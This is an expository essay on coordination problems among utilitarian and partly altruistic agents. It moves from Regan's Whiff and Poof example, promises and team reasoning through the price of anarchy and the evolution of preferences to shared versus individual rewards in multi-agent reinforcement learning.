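In Regan's central example, two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and can't influence each other's choice. The numbers are units of total value.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Whiff and Poof are both act-utilitarians, so each tries to do whichever act has the best consequences. If both push, each has succeeded, because either one would have lowered the total from 10 to 0 by not pushing. If neither pushes, each has also succeeded, because either one would have lowered the total from 6 to 0 by pushing alone. In the second case, both have done what act-utilitarianism requires, but the total is 4 units lower than if both had pushed.

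Such totals can arise from a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator loses 6. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The total is 10 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 0 if only one defects. If both players aim to maximise the total, neither is tempted to exploit the other, but they still have to coordinate.

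Parfit calls utilitarianism "indeterminate" in such cases and considers this a lesser fault than being self-defeating, since the theory never requires people to depart from the best outcome. That seems right, but people who follow the theory can still end up worse off than people who break it. In Parfit's example, two people each have three options. We can assign totals that fit his ranking: 1 if both choose the first option, 2 if both choose the second, 3 if one chooses the second and the other the third, and 0 otherwise. Two people who both choose the first option have followed the theory, because either would reduce the total to 0 by switching alone. Their total is still lower than that of two people who both choose the second option, who have broken the theory because either could have raised the total to 3 by switching to the third.

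The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that rational people of goodwill, who knew this about each other, would act as if they had agreed on the best combination, so Whiff and Poof would both push. Regan replies that this may be good sense but doesn't follow from act-utilitarianism, which tells Whiff to respond to what Poof actually does, even if that is foolish. We also can't say that two people in identical positions must do the same thing and so should choose the best thing they can both do. Regan changes the totals to 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Pushing is then the best thing they can both do, but the total would be higher if only one of them pushed.

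Whiff could instead estimate how likely Poof is to push. If the probability is p, pushing is worth 10p and not pushing is worth 6(1 − p), so Whiff should push if p is more than 3/8. If he has no idea and assumes even odds, he will push, and so will Poof if he reasons the same way. In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Hayward reports an objection from Michael Bacharach and others that Whiff starts by treating Poof's choice as a coin toss and ends up able to predict it with certainty. Hayward thinks Whiff could avoid the contradiction by never going on to predict Poof's choice, though Whiff would then be treating himself as someone who reasons and Poof as a force of nature. Assuming even odds is also much less helpful in a large group that needs nearly everyone to take part.

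### Promises among utilitarians

Whiff could tell Poof that he is going to push. Promises are useless to selfish players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but Whiff has no reason to mislead Poof, and wants to push if Poof believes him. In 1967, however, the philosopher D. H. Hodgson argued that people who knew one another to be perfect act-utilitarians couldn't rely on promises, or even on what others told them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* sets out his argument in steps.

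Suppose Bob asks Ann which of two platforms the last train leaves from. Ann will tell the truth only if that has the best consequences, which it does only if Bob will act on what she says. If she expected him to go to the platform she didn't name, she would name the wrong one. Bob knows this, so he has reason to believe her only if he thinks she expects him to believe her. But she has no reason to expect that until he has a reason to believe her. Bob would also catch his train if Ann lied and he did the opposite of what she said. The game therefore has two equally good equilibria, and act-utilitarianism doesn't favour either. Promises have the same problem. Ann will keep her promise to meet Bob only if he will rely on it, and he will rely on it only if he expects her to keep it.

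Peter Singer replied that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. At a station with ten platforms, Bob would find the train if Ann told the truth and he believed her, but if she lied and he disbelieved her, he would still have nine platforms to choose from. This gives telling the truth a slight advantage, which each of them can expect the other to notice. But the handout objects that some questions can only be answered yes or no. Singer also suggested that Ann has a reason to tell the truth because doing so supports a useful practice. Hodgson answered that people who form a habit of telling the truth even when a lie would do more good have partly given up act-utilitarianism.

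In a 1972 reply summarised on PhilArchive, David Lewis found a simpler fault in the argument. Hodgson tacitly assumes that his utilitarians know only what he says in describing the example. Real people have other premises. If Bob knows that people at stations usually tell the truth, he will believe Ann, and if Ann knows he will, she does the most good by telling the truth. Allan Gibbard similarly defended agreements between act-utilitarians, arguing that once the parties expect each other to keep an agreement, each does the most good by keeping it.

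*Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* objects that a society of ideal act-utilitarians could never establish such a precedent, because communication already depends on the expectations it is meant to create. This may be true of people who have only the principle of utility to reason from. But a convention can begin by accident, or among people who aren't utilitarians, and utilitarians would then have good reason to continue it. Alexander Pruss argues, though he is far from confident, that communication is possible only if at least one person follows conventions for some reason other than their consequences. As he says, this wouldn't refute utilitarianism, which can recommend that some people think that way.

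For Lewis, conventions are how people solve coordination problems in general. Lepore and Stone explain in *David Lewis on Convention* that conventions rest on people's knowledge and experience of how others behave. *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* similarly treats institutions as equilibria that give individuals specific responsibilities. It argues that the principle of utility gives people no useful guidance unless they have some knowledge of what others will do.

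Whiff and Poof reach a total of 10 if they have a convention of pushing. If they have always left the buttons alone, they will stay at 6, because either of them would lower the total to 0 by pushing alone. They need to change their expectations together, which they can do by talking if they trust each other's words. A convention is even more useful for Regan's other totals, where exactly one of them should push, because they can use it to settle whose turn it is.

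### Choosing a rule for everyone

Harsanyi wanted utilitarians to choose among rules instead of single acts. A rule utilitarian follows the rule that would produce the most total welfare if everyone like her followed it. Harsanyi's *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* argues that this differs from act utilitarianism partly because of what people expect of one another. If everyone knows that people keep their promises, they can make plans they would otherwise not risk. The effects of keeping one promise don't include these benefits.

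He also used voting examples to show the gains from coordination. *Consequentialism and voting* works through one of them. A thousand people who can't communicate all want a measure to pass, and it passes only if every one of them votes. Suppose each person loses 1 unit by voting and the measure is worth 2,000 units to the group. The group gains a net 1,000 units if everybody votes and nothing if everybody stays at home.

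An act-utilitarian should vote if there is at least a 1 in 2,000 chance that the other 999 will all vote. Her vote raises the total by 1,999 units if they do and lowers it by 1 unit otherwise. Harsanyi mistakenly thought that she would vote only if she was reasonably sure that all the others would.

If the others decide independently, the chance is this high only when each of them is at least 99.2% likely to vote. Someone who thought each of them had a 50% chance of voting would stay at home. If everybody expects everybody else to stay at home, nobody can raise the total by voting alone. Harsanyi overstated how confident an act-utilitarian needs to be, but he was right that a group of them could fail to pass the measure.

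Rule utilitarians all vote, because everyone voting is better than everyone staying at home. But their rule has to allow for people who mean to vote and don't. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being ill on the day, there is only about a 37% chance that everyone turns up, and the group loses about 264 units on average. A careful rule utilitarian would therefore choose a rule under which nobody votes on a measure like this one, and the act utilitarians would have been right to stay at home.

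Under rule utilitarianism, both players in Regan's case should push, for a total of 10. Suppose Poof isn't a rule utilitarian and Whiff knows that Poof won't push. If Whiff still follows the rule and pushes, the total is 0 instead of 6, and he seems to care more about the rule than about the good it was supposed to do. We might add an exception, so that each player should push unless the other won't. But if neither pushes, both have followed this rule too, and the total is only 6.

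### Asking what we should do

Whiff and Poof could also begin from a different question. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* describes two footballers who have no time to talk. One must pass left or right, and the other must run left or right to meet the ball. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and none if they go different ways. The day before the match, their coach tells them they should both go right. The first player replies that right is a good choice for him only if his teammate also goes right, and that the coach has given neither of them a reason to do so.

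The coach tells the two players what they should do together, while a player wants to know what he should do given what he expects of his teammate. In team reasoning, each person takes the coach's view, working out which combination of acts is best for the group and then doing their part in it. Sugden traces the idea to Hodgson, and Bacharach developed it into a detailed theory. Team reasoning fits the fact that most people find such games very easy.

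The philosopher David Gauthier thought no new kind of reasoning was necessary. In 1975 he proposed adding a principle to act-utilitarianism: if one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, each player should do her part in it. Sugden objects that the players as a group would maximise the total by following this principle, but an individual act-utilitarian has a reason to follow it only if she expects the others to. Gauthier doesn't explain why she would expect this.

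I think the objection is logically sound, but a player may have good evidence about how people usually think. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people can coordinate using almost any clue they expect others to notice, and later experiments with money at stake supported him. In one of Gauthier's examples, two people have agreed to meet off a train, but trains from the same town reach two London stations at the same time. They can both go to the station whose line carries more passengers, even though neither cares where they meet. In Regan's case, the larger total is an obvious clue.

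Two team reasoners get 10 in Regan's case. If only Whiff reasons as a team and Poof doesn't push, the total is 0, as with a simple rule. Bacharach therefore considered plans that allow for members who may not be thinking as a team. Suppose Whiff and Poof each have a 3/4 chance of thinking as a team and otherwise don't push. If they push whenever they think as a team, they get 10 with probability 9/16 and 6 with probability 1/16, for an average of 6. They would also get 6 by never pushing, so the plan to push is worth adopting only if each has more than a 3/4 chance of thinking as a team.

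### Finding out who will co-operate

In Regan's remedy, which he calls co-operative utilitarianism, each person first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best consequences. She then does her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. If Whiff and Poof are both co-operators, they recognise each other and both push, for a total of 10. If Poof isn't a co-operator and won't push, Whiff is a group of one, and his best plan is to leave his button alone, for a total of 6.

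Regan calls a theory adaptable if the people who satisfy it, however many they are, always produce the best total they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proves that no theory can be adaptable if it only tells people which acts to do. In his example, an adaptable theory must let Whiff leave his button alone if Poof isn't pushing, since that is the best Whiff can do. The same holds for Poof if Whiff isn't pushing. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory, but their total is 6, which is less than they could produce together. An adaptable theory therefore has to require something besides acts, and Regan's requires people to decide in a particular way.

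The first step may be circular. To know whether Poof is a co-operator, Whiff has to know whether Poof has identified him as one, and Poof has the same problem. Jonathan Harrison had dismissed a similar proposal by the economist Roy Harrod as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan spends two difficult chapters and an appendix arguing that the idea is logically sound.

Even if Regan is right, he has mainly shown what people should do once they know who will co-operate. Whiff still needs evidence about whether Poof will co-operate, and he would normally get it from conversation or past behaviour. When only one of them should push, there are two equally good plans, and they need a convention to choose between them. In larger groups, each member may have different information and the best plan may take a lot of computation to find, which becomes important when we train learning agents. Regan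 also doesn't count the consequences of using the decision procedure when he judges whether a theory is adaptable. If two swimmers spend so long establishing that they are both co-operators that a child drowns, his definition doesn't take the death into account.

### The altruist's dilemma

Hayward thinks people who try to do good face this problem in real life. He imagines Henry, a graduate who wants to improve the world as much as he can. An organisation of effective altruists, who use evidence to find the most useful ways of doing good, advises him to earn a high salary and give to charity. Political reform would be very valuable, it tells him, but is unlikely to succeed. Henry accepts this, then realises that many graduates like him have taken the same advice. If they had all campaigned for the reform instead, it would probably have succeeded.

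Suppose there are a hundred such graduates. Each produces 1 unit by giving to charity, and the reform is worth 300 units but needs at least seventy campaigners. If all hundred give, the total is 100. If seventy campaign and thirty give, it is 330. But when everyone else gives, Henry would only waste 1 unit by campaigning. Even if he assumes that each of the others is as likely to campaign as to give, the chance that exactly sixty-nine of them will campaign, so that he would secure the reform by joining them, is only about 1 in 31,000. Campaigning would then add about 0.01 units to the total and giving would add 1, so he gives.

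The philosopher Brian Berkey has defended effective altruism against a related criticism, that it neglects systemic change. He argues that if reform is the most effective way to do good, effective altruists' own principles require them to pursue it, and at worst they have misapplied those principles. Hayward replies that the principles don't determine whether graduates should choose reform. Reform is the best choice for each graduate if enough of the others choose it, and the others will choose it only if they also believe it is best.

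Team reasoning doesn't help Henry unless enough of the others use it too. Hayward concludes that utilitarians have one kind of reason to do their part in the best plan for the group and another to do the most good given what others will probably do, and that neither takes priority. He wants social norms, solidarity and sometimes sanctions to make people co-operate by default, so that both kinds of reason support the same act.

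The dilemma depends heavily on the numbers, however. If the reform needed only sixty campaigners and the graduates treated one another's choices as coin tosses, Henry would see about a 1.3% chance that exactly fifty-nine of the others campaigned. Campaigning would then add almost 4 units on average, so he and all the other graduates would campaign.

A public pledge might also achieve much of what Hayward wants from norms and sanctions. Parfit describes agreements in which each person promises to contribute on condition that the others promise too. Here the organisation could ask graduates to pledge to campaign if at least seventy sign up, and choose seventy at random if more do. Nobody can lower the total by signing. Once seventy have signed and the rest have gone to work for charity, a campaigner who dropped out would lose 300 units to gain 1. These graduates all want to maximise the total,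 so they wouldn't be tempted, as selfish people would be, to let others do the campaigning.

Hayward doubts that the organisation's advice alone could change what its followers should do, because they would still have most reason to give as long as they expected one another to give. This is Hodgson's circle again, and Lewis's reply also applies. If the graduates can see that many of their peers follow the organisation's advice, they have evidence about what the others will do when it tells them all to campaign. It is harder to say whether the reform would succeed even then. Hayward stipulates that its chances depend almost entirely on how many people are willing to work for it, but most real reforms also have opponents, who can organise in response.

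## Players who care partly about the total

The experiments in the second section suggest that many people care about both their own gain and the total. Designers can also build a mixture of the two into a learning agent's reward. In the simplest model, a player maximises

(1 − α) × own gain + α × total

where the altruism weight α runs from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for a utilitarian. Because the total includes the player's own gain, this is the same as her own gain plus α times everybody else's. A player with an α of 1/4 therefore counts another person's point as a quarter of one of her own. In Charness and Rabin's games, about half the choosers gave up 25 units so that someone else could have 350 more, which requires an α of only 1/14.

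### Thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, if player 2 cooperates, player 1 gains 2 points by defecting and player 2 loses 3, so player 1 cooperates if 3α is more than 2. If player 2 defects, player 1 gains only 1 point by defecting and player 2 loses 4, so player 1 cooperates if 4α is more than 1. If both players have the same α, there are three ranges to consider, which are below 1/4, between 1/4 and 2/3, and above 2/3.

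| α | Each player's best choice | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect, whatever the other does | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | The opposite of what the other does | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate, whatever the other does | 3 and 3 | 6 |

In the middle range, the total is higher than it is between selfish players, but one player exploits the other, who gets 0 points instead of the 1 she would have got if both were selfish. Each would rather be the one who defects, so each benefits from convincing the other that she will. If they can't agree on who cooperates, they may choose at random. With an α of 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which each cooperates two-thirds of the time. The total then averages about 5.1, but both defect one time in nine.

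The pattern is different in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, which has the same totals as Whiff and Poof's buttons. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 point and the other player loses 11, so an α above 1/11 makes cooperation the best reply to cooperation. But no α up to 1 makes cooperation the best reply to defection, because a player who cooperates alone loses more than the defector gains. Two players with an α of 1/2 may therefore both cooperate or both defect, and they need some way to coordinate.

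### How much concern is enough

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, turned the upper threshold into a general measure. They add the total, multiplied by a number a, to each player's own payoff, and define a game's selfishness level as the smallest a for which some outcome with the largest total is a Nash equilibrium. This is the same model on a different scale, with α = a/(1 + a). The level is the largest ratio of a player's gain from leaving the best outcome to the resulting fall in the total. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 2 and the total falls by 1, so the level is 2 and α is 2/3.

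The selfishness level measures something different from the price of anarchy. Lower payoffs for mutual defection raise the price of anarchy, but the selfishness level stays at 2 because leaving mutual cooperation is no more tempting. Adding 100 to every payoff doesn't change the level either. But the level depends on how we compare the players' gains. If we multiply only player 2's payoffs by 10, the total is largest when she exploits player 1, and an α of 1/40 is enough to make player 1 accept being exploited.

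The measure also helps explain when people contribute to a common fund. Suppose four people can each pay into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. Someone who pays in £1 gets 50p back and gives the others £1.50 between them, so an α of 1/3 is enough for her to contribute. With a hundred people, she gets 2p back and gives the others £1.98, so she needs an α of about 0.49. The formula suggests that people in larger groups will be more tempted to keep their money, and that people will be less tempted when the fund multiplies it by more. Apt and Schäfer note that experimenters have observed both effects.

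In some games the level is infinite, so players reach the best total only if α is exactly 1. Apt and Schäfer show this for a model of an overused common resource and for firms that choose how much to produce. At the best total, producing slightly more barely changes the total but benefits the firm that does it, so even a slightly selfish firm will produce more.

Partial concern can still help when the level is infinite. Drivers on Pigou's two roads, from the fourth section, also reach the best split only when α is 1. A driver on the narrow road counts her own time plus α times the delay she causes others, or x + αx hours. She compares this with an hour on the wide road, so a share 1/(1 + α) of drivers takes the narrow road. The average trip takes 60 minutes when α is 0, about 50 when it is 1/4, about 47 when it is 1/2 and 45 when it is 1. Drivers who count others' time at half their own therefore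 save about 13 of the 15 minutes that full altruists would.

### Why the worst equilibrium can get worse

According to Bilò, Chen and Kempe showed that with very many small players, like Pigou's drivers, the price of anarchy falls as all of them become more altruistic. With a few large players and linear delays, however, Chen and colleagues give the price of anarchy as

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

which rises from 5/2 for selfish players to 3 for utilitarians. The best equilibrium improves at the same time. Its cost is at most 2/(1 + α) times the lowest possible cost, and this limit falls from 2 to 1.

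A variation on the three-company example from the fourth section shows how concern for others can keep a group in a bad equilibrium. Each company can again use either its own press and lathe or the other two companies' presses and the next company's lathe. The only change is that a press now takes 1.5 hours instead of 1 for each company using it. If all three companies use their own machines, each needs 2.5 hours, for a total of 7.5. If all three send their jobs out, each needs 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 hours, for a total of 21.

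Selfish companies never stay in the bad arrangement. If company 1 goes back to its own machines while the others send their jobs out, its press has three users and its lathe has two, so it needs 6.5 hours, half an hour less than before. A selfish company does best with its own machines whatever the others do, so the total is 7.5.

If company 1 is altruistic, it also considers company 3, which is using company 1's lathe and would have to wait an extra hour. (The effects on the presses cancel out for each of the other two companies.) Company 1 would save only half an hour by moving, so it stays where it is if α is more than 1/2. The other companies reason the same way, so all three stay where they are and the total remains 21.

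If company 1 moved anyway, the total would rise to 21.5, then fall to 17 when company 2 moved and to 7.5 when company 3 did. Selfish companies reach 7.5 because none of them minds making things worse for the others at the first step. Altruists would gain even more from moving together, but they would have to plan to do so.

Altruism may also make it harder for players to reach a stable outcome. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) finds that altruists can affect whether such games have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Bilò gives three-player examples that have no such equilibrium even though delays are linear. In these examples, the players' concern for one another isn't mutual or some players care about others more than themselves.

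He also proves that when players care about some people more than others, but none cares about anyone else more than herself, the price of anarchy can reach 17/3, or about 5.7. If players can care more about others than about themselves, it has no limit.

### Games that react differently to altruism

In cost-sharing games, the worst equilibrium can get worse without limit. Suppose ten households can heat their homes from either of two plants, and those who use a plant split its cost equally. One plant costs £100 and the other £1,000. If all ten use the expensive plant, each pays £100. A household that switched alone would also pay £100, so none has a reason to switch. If the expensive plant cost more than £1,000, a selfish household would switch, so the price of anarchy is 10.

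Households with an α of 1/2 can get stuck with a plant that costs £2,000. Each pays £200, so a household that left would save £100, but the other nine would have to pay £200 more between them. The household counts their loss at half weight, which cancels out its saving. With an α of 0.9, the households can get stuck with a plant that costs £10,000. The first household to leave always adds £100 to the total cost, because the group then pays for both plants, so a full altruist never leaves first. Chen and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy with n players is n/(1 − α).

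In valid utility games, the price of anarchy is 2, whatever the players' altruism weights. The total in these games depends on which places or resources the players cover between them. Each additional place or resource adds no more to the total than it would have added to a smaller set, and each player's own gain is at least what she adds to the total.

In one such game, Ann can visit either of two villages, while Bob can visit the first village or stay at home. Each visited village adds 1 unit to the total, however many people visit it. Ann gets 1 unit wherever she goes, and Bob gets 1 only if he visits a village that Ann doesn't. If Ann is in the first village and Bob is at home, the total is 1, and neither can raise it alone. The total would be 2 if Ann went to the second village and Bob to the first.

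Altruism helps when every player chooses one resource from the same list and the delays are linear, as when people decide which of several queues to join. The price of anarchy is then 4/(3 + α), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. It also falls if a share of the players are full altruists and the rest are selfish. But these results hold only if nobody randomises. If two people each toss a coin to choose between two identical queues, their waits total 3 units on average, instead of the 2 units if they joined different queues, and neither can do better by changing only her own plan, however altruistic she is.

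### When partial altruism lowers total welfare

The economist Kenneth Corts argued that concern for others can lower total welfare in two ways. The abstract of *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) states that altruistic preferences can create coordination problems that selfish players don't have, as in the three-company example. Even without a coordination problem, the total can be lower than among selfish players if players care about others but put more weight on themselves.

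A simple game illustrates his second point. Bob decides whether to take a job, and his sister Ann then decides whether to support him. The table gives Ann's gain first and Bob's second.

| | Ann supports Bob | Ann doesn't support Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob works** | −3, 7 (total 4) | 0, 6 (total 6) |
| **Bob doesn't work** | −3, 8 (total 5) | 0, 0 (total 0) |

If both are selfish, Bob knows that Ann won't support him, so he works and the total is 6. If both have an α of 1/2, Ann supports him only when he doesn't work, because her support then gives him 8 units, which count as 4 for her, and she loses 3. Bob moves first and can foresee this, so there is nothing to coordinate. If he works, he gets 6. If he doesn't, he gets 8 minus half of Ann's loss of 3, or 6.5. So he doesn't work, and the total is 5.

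The total is 5 whenever Ann and Bob share an α between 3/8 and 2/3. Below that range Ann refuses to support Bob, and above it Bob cares too much about her loss to rely on her. The economist James Buchanan called this kind of problem the Samaritan's dilemma.

Altruism can also weaken the punishments that support cooperation. Povey (2012), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, analysed a model of repeated interaction in which people punish those who harm others. More altruistic people are less tempted to do harm but also less willing to punish it. Some punishments also hurt them less, such as a fine that goes to other people. When altruism is slightly below 1, the efficient equilibrium breaks down, because people still have a small reason to do harm but punishment no longer deters them. Povey describes the model as highly stylised, though he expects the same effects in more specific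 cases.

Rules that ask people to reveal their preferences can also fail. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) study a situation in which the other players together do what is best for each player, given her own action. Such players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an organiser wants a rule that works however people rank the options and never picks an option when everyone prefers another. With these players, the only rules that reliably work always give one particular person her favourite option. With three or more selfish players, other rules also work, such as letting one person name another who then decides.

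This result may not apply to people with a moderate α, because its players give no weight to their own gain. Savva and colleagues also cite Kucuksenel, who found that more altruism brings the provision of public goods closer to the efficient level.

### When only some players are altruists

Most of the examples so far have given everybody the same α. If a full altruist plays the prisoner's dilemma with a selfish player, the altruist cooperates and gets 0, while the other player gets 5. By her own standard she has chosen correctly, because the total is 5 and would have been only 2 if she had defected. In larger groups, however, altruists can make sacrifices that benefit almost nobody.

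Suppose three roads lead to a town. Half the drivers live in the north and can take the northern or middle road. The other half live in the south and can take the southern or middle road. The northern road always takes just under two hours and the southern road just over one. The middle road takes 2x hours when a share x of all drivers use it. If all drivers are selfish, the northerners take the middle road, almost all the southerners take the southern road, and every trip takes about an hour.

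Suppose that the northerners become full altruists. Each of them on the middle road spends an hour there and delays the others by another hour in total, so she switches to the northern road to spare them that delay. But a selfish southerner then takes her place. Eventually, all the northerners take almost two hours, the southerners still take an hour, and the average trip takes about one and a half hours. If the southerners were full altruists too, they would leave the middle road to the northerners, and everybody would take about an hour again.

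Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proves that this is the worst case with linear delays, for networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. Altruists can raise the total by up to half when they make up half the traffic, and by less when their share is closer to 0 or 1. When delays grow with the fourth power of traffic, altruists can triple the total. Both ratios are higher than the price of anarchy for selfish drivers. Brown adds that a toll equal to the delay each driver causes can raise the total just as much if some drivers ignore it.

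These are worst cases, and they depend on which drivers can use which roads. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, show that on the same kind of network, having more altruists never increases the total delay if every driver can take every route. Their proof covers delays that are sums of powers of traffic. Both papers are motivated by self-driving cars. An operator of such cars would therefore want to know which routes other drivers can't use before programming its cars to take other drivers' delays into account.

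### Which preferences spread

If altruists do worse than the selfish people around them, they may become rarer over time. Suppose points in the prisoner's dilemma determine how many children a player has, or how many people imitate her, and each player always cooperates or always defects. If players meet at random and a share f of them cooperate, a cooperator gets 3f on average and a defector gets 1 + 4f. Defectors do better whatever f is, so cooperators die out, even though a population of cooperators would get three times as many points as a population of defectors.

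Cooperators can survive if players tend to meet their own type. Suppose each player meets someone of her own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A rare cooperator among defectors gets about 3r, while the defectors get about 1, so cooperation spreads if r is more than 1/3. A rare defector among cooperators gets r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r, while the cooperators get about 3, so defection can't spread if r is more than 1/2. If r is between 1/3 and 1/2, the population ends up as a mixture of both types.

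Players may meet others of their own type because they inherit their behaviour and deal mostly with relatives, or because they learn it from the neighbours they deal with.

In 2013 the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked which preferences would survive if people chose their strategies freely and evolution acted only on their preferences. They considered a player called *homo moralis*, who weighs her own gain against what she would get if others acted as she does. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) gives a version for many people, in which each person chooses as if each other person would independently switch to her strategy with probability κ. She is selfish if κ is 0, and if κ is 1 she follows a rule like Kant's, choosing the strategy that would be best for her if everyone used it.

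In the prisoner's dilemma, such a player expects 3κ from cooperating and 1 from defecting if her partner defects. If her partner cooperates, she expects 3 from cooperating and 5 − 4κ from defecting. These formulas are the same as those for cooperators and defectors when like meets like, with κ in place of r.

*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reports that Alger and Weibull proved that evolution leads to a κ equal to the degree to which players tend to meet others of their own type. A player with this κ imagines as much similarity between herself and her partner as there really is, so the choice that looks best to her also leaves the most descendants. If people meet at random, κ is 0 and the selfish player survives.

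This differs slightly from caring about the total. In our prisoner's dilemma, a player with an α of 0.6 does the opposite of what her partner does, so two such players get a total of 5. A player with a κ of 0.6 always cooperates, so two such players get 6. In simpler games, where cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, both kinds of player cooperate if their weight, α or κ, is more than c/b.

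A player with a κ of 1 would also avoid some of the coordination failures in the previous section. In Regan's case, Whiff would push his button because 10 is better than 6. But such a player has no advantage when the best plan requires people to do different things, as when exactly one of them should push.

Punishment may slow the spread of altruism even when it helps people cooperate. In Povey's simulations, altruism could spread through group selection, in which groups with more altruists do better and grow faster. People evolved to be less altruistic when they could punish one another, presumably because selfish people who fear punishment also cooperate, which reduces the advantage of altruistic groups. The effect on the population's overall welfare was ambiguous.

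## Training learning agents on individual or shared reward

A designer can choose what a learning agent maximises, whereas people's preferences evolved without anyone planning them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. The designer writes the rule that calculates the reward, which takes the place of a player's payoff in game theory.

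When several agents learn side by side, the designer can give each an individual reward, based only on its own results, or give them all a shared reward, based on the whole group's results. Individual rewards produce agents that pursue their own gain, while a shared reward produces a common-payoff game. The shared reward can be either the group's total or its average, because in a group of fixed size the same behaviour maximises both.

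Trained agents can do badly because they were given the wrong reward or because they failed to learn how to earn it. We can often tell which by checking whether they could have earned more of their own reward. If agents were trained on individual rewards and none could have earned more by changing only its own behaviour, the training worked and the problem is the choice of reward. If agents with a shared reward reach a low total when a higher one was possible, the learning failed.

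### Individual rewards and social dilemmas

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more, so two agents with individual rewards will usually learn to defect. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, tested this with 25 agents paired at random. Two cooperators earned 4 units each, two defectors earned nothing, and a defector who met a cooperator earned 5 while the cooperator lost 1. Agents with individual rewards immediately learned to defect against everyone, while agents who shared the rewards of all 25 learned to cooperate with everyone.

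Radke and colleagues also divided the agents into five teams and gave each agent its team's average reward. These agents cooperated with their teammates, and almost all of them cooperated with outsiders too. Their teams would have earned more if they had defected against outsiders, but they did not learn to do so, and the whole group was better off as a result.

Most experiments now use richer games, such as Cleanup, which Edward Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018. Agents move around a grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other, and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Waste collects in the river, and apples stop growing when there is too much of it. An agent can clean the river, but it earns nothing for cleaning and can't eat at the same time. Each agent earns more by staying in the orchard while others clean, but if they all stay there, the apples run out.

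People who play Cleanup face the same conflict. In the experiment described in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), participants who contributed more earned less than others in their group, but groups that contributed more ate more apples.

Radke and colleagues trained groups of six agents in Cleanup under 21 different reward rules, and individual rewards led to the lowest average. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) also found in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that agents with individual rewards rarely cleaned. In another of their games, Escape Room, a door opens if at least half the agents pull a lever at the same time. Pulling costs 1 point, and each agent waiting at the door earns 10. Five agents could earn 17 points together if three pulled and two waited, but selfish agents never learned to pull, so the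 group earned nothing. The objective is at fault, because pulling the lever only ever helps other agents.

The result can be better in a very small group. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup in which half of all attempts to clean fail. With individual rewards, one agent cleaned and the other took a free ride in all ten trials. Presumably one agent in a pair eats enough of the extra apples to make cleaning worthwhile when the other won't do it. But the pair collected only about 120 apples in 1,000 steps, far fewer than agents with other rewards.

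A designer can also keep individual rewards and let the agents adjust them. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which an agent reports its reward to its neighbours when it does at least as well as it expected. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

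Suppose a defector earns 5 points against a cooperator whose recent average is 0. The difference is −5, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5. Two agents who do equally well exchange nothing. An agent then earns more by cooperating than by defecting, whether the other agent cooperates (3 points rather than 0) or defects (5 rather than 1). Altmann and colleagues show that the method favours cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, though they don't claim that learning agents will always learn to cooperate. The method assumes that a point is worth the same to both agents.

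### The same aim but different information

A shared reward removes the conflict between agents, but they may still know different things. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner defined a team as a group whose members have the same aim but different information. Team theory is the study of what rule each member should follow given what she can observe.

Suppose Ann and Bob run a repair service and care only about its total profit. A repair is worth 10 units. A trip to do it costs 2 units if the person going is free and 8 if that person is busy. Each is free half the time, and neither knows whether the other is. Their best rule is for each to go only when free. The repair then gets done three-quarters of the time, which is worth 7.5 units on average. Their trips cost an average of 2 units in total, leaving a profit of 5.5. If Ann always went and Bob never did,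 they would make only 5.

If they could phone each other, exactly one of them would always go, and it would be someone who was free if either of them was. They would then make 6.5 units on average. Without a phone they make one unit less because both turn up on some days and neither does on others, not because they are selfish. They can therefore use team theory to work out how much a phone is worth.

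Learning agents usually act many times, and their actions change the situation they face next. Computer scientists describe this with a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It specifies the possible states of the world, how the agents' combined actions change the state, what each agent observes and the reward they all share. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is the same model as a common-payoff game in which the players act repeatedly and see only part of the state.

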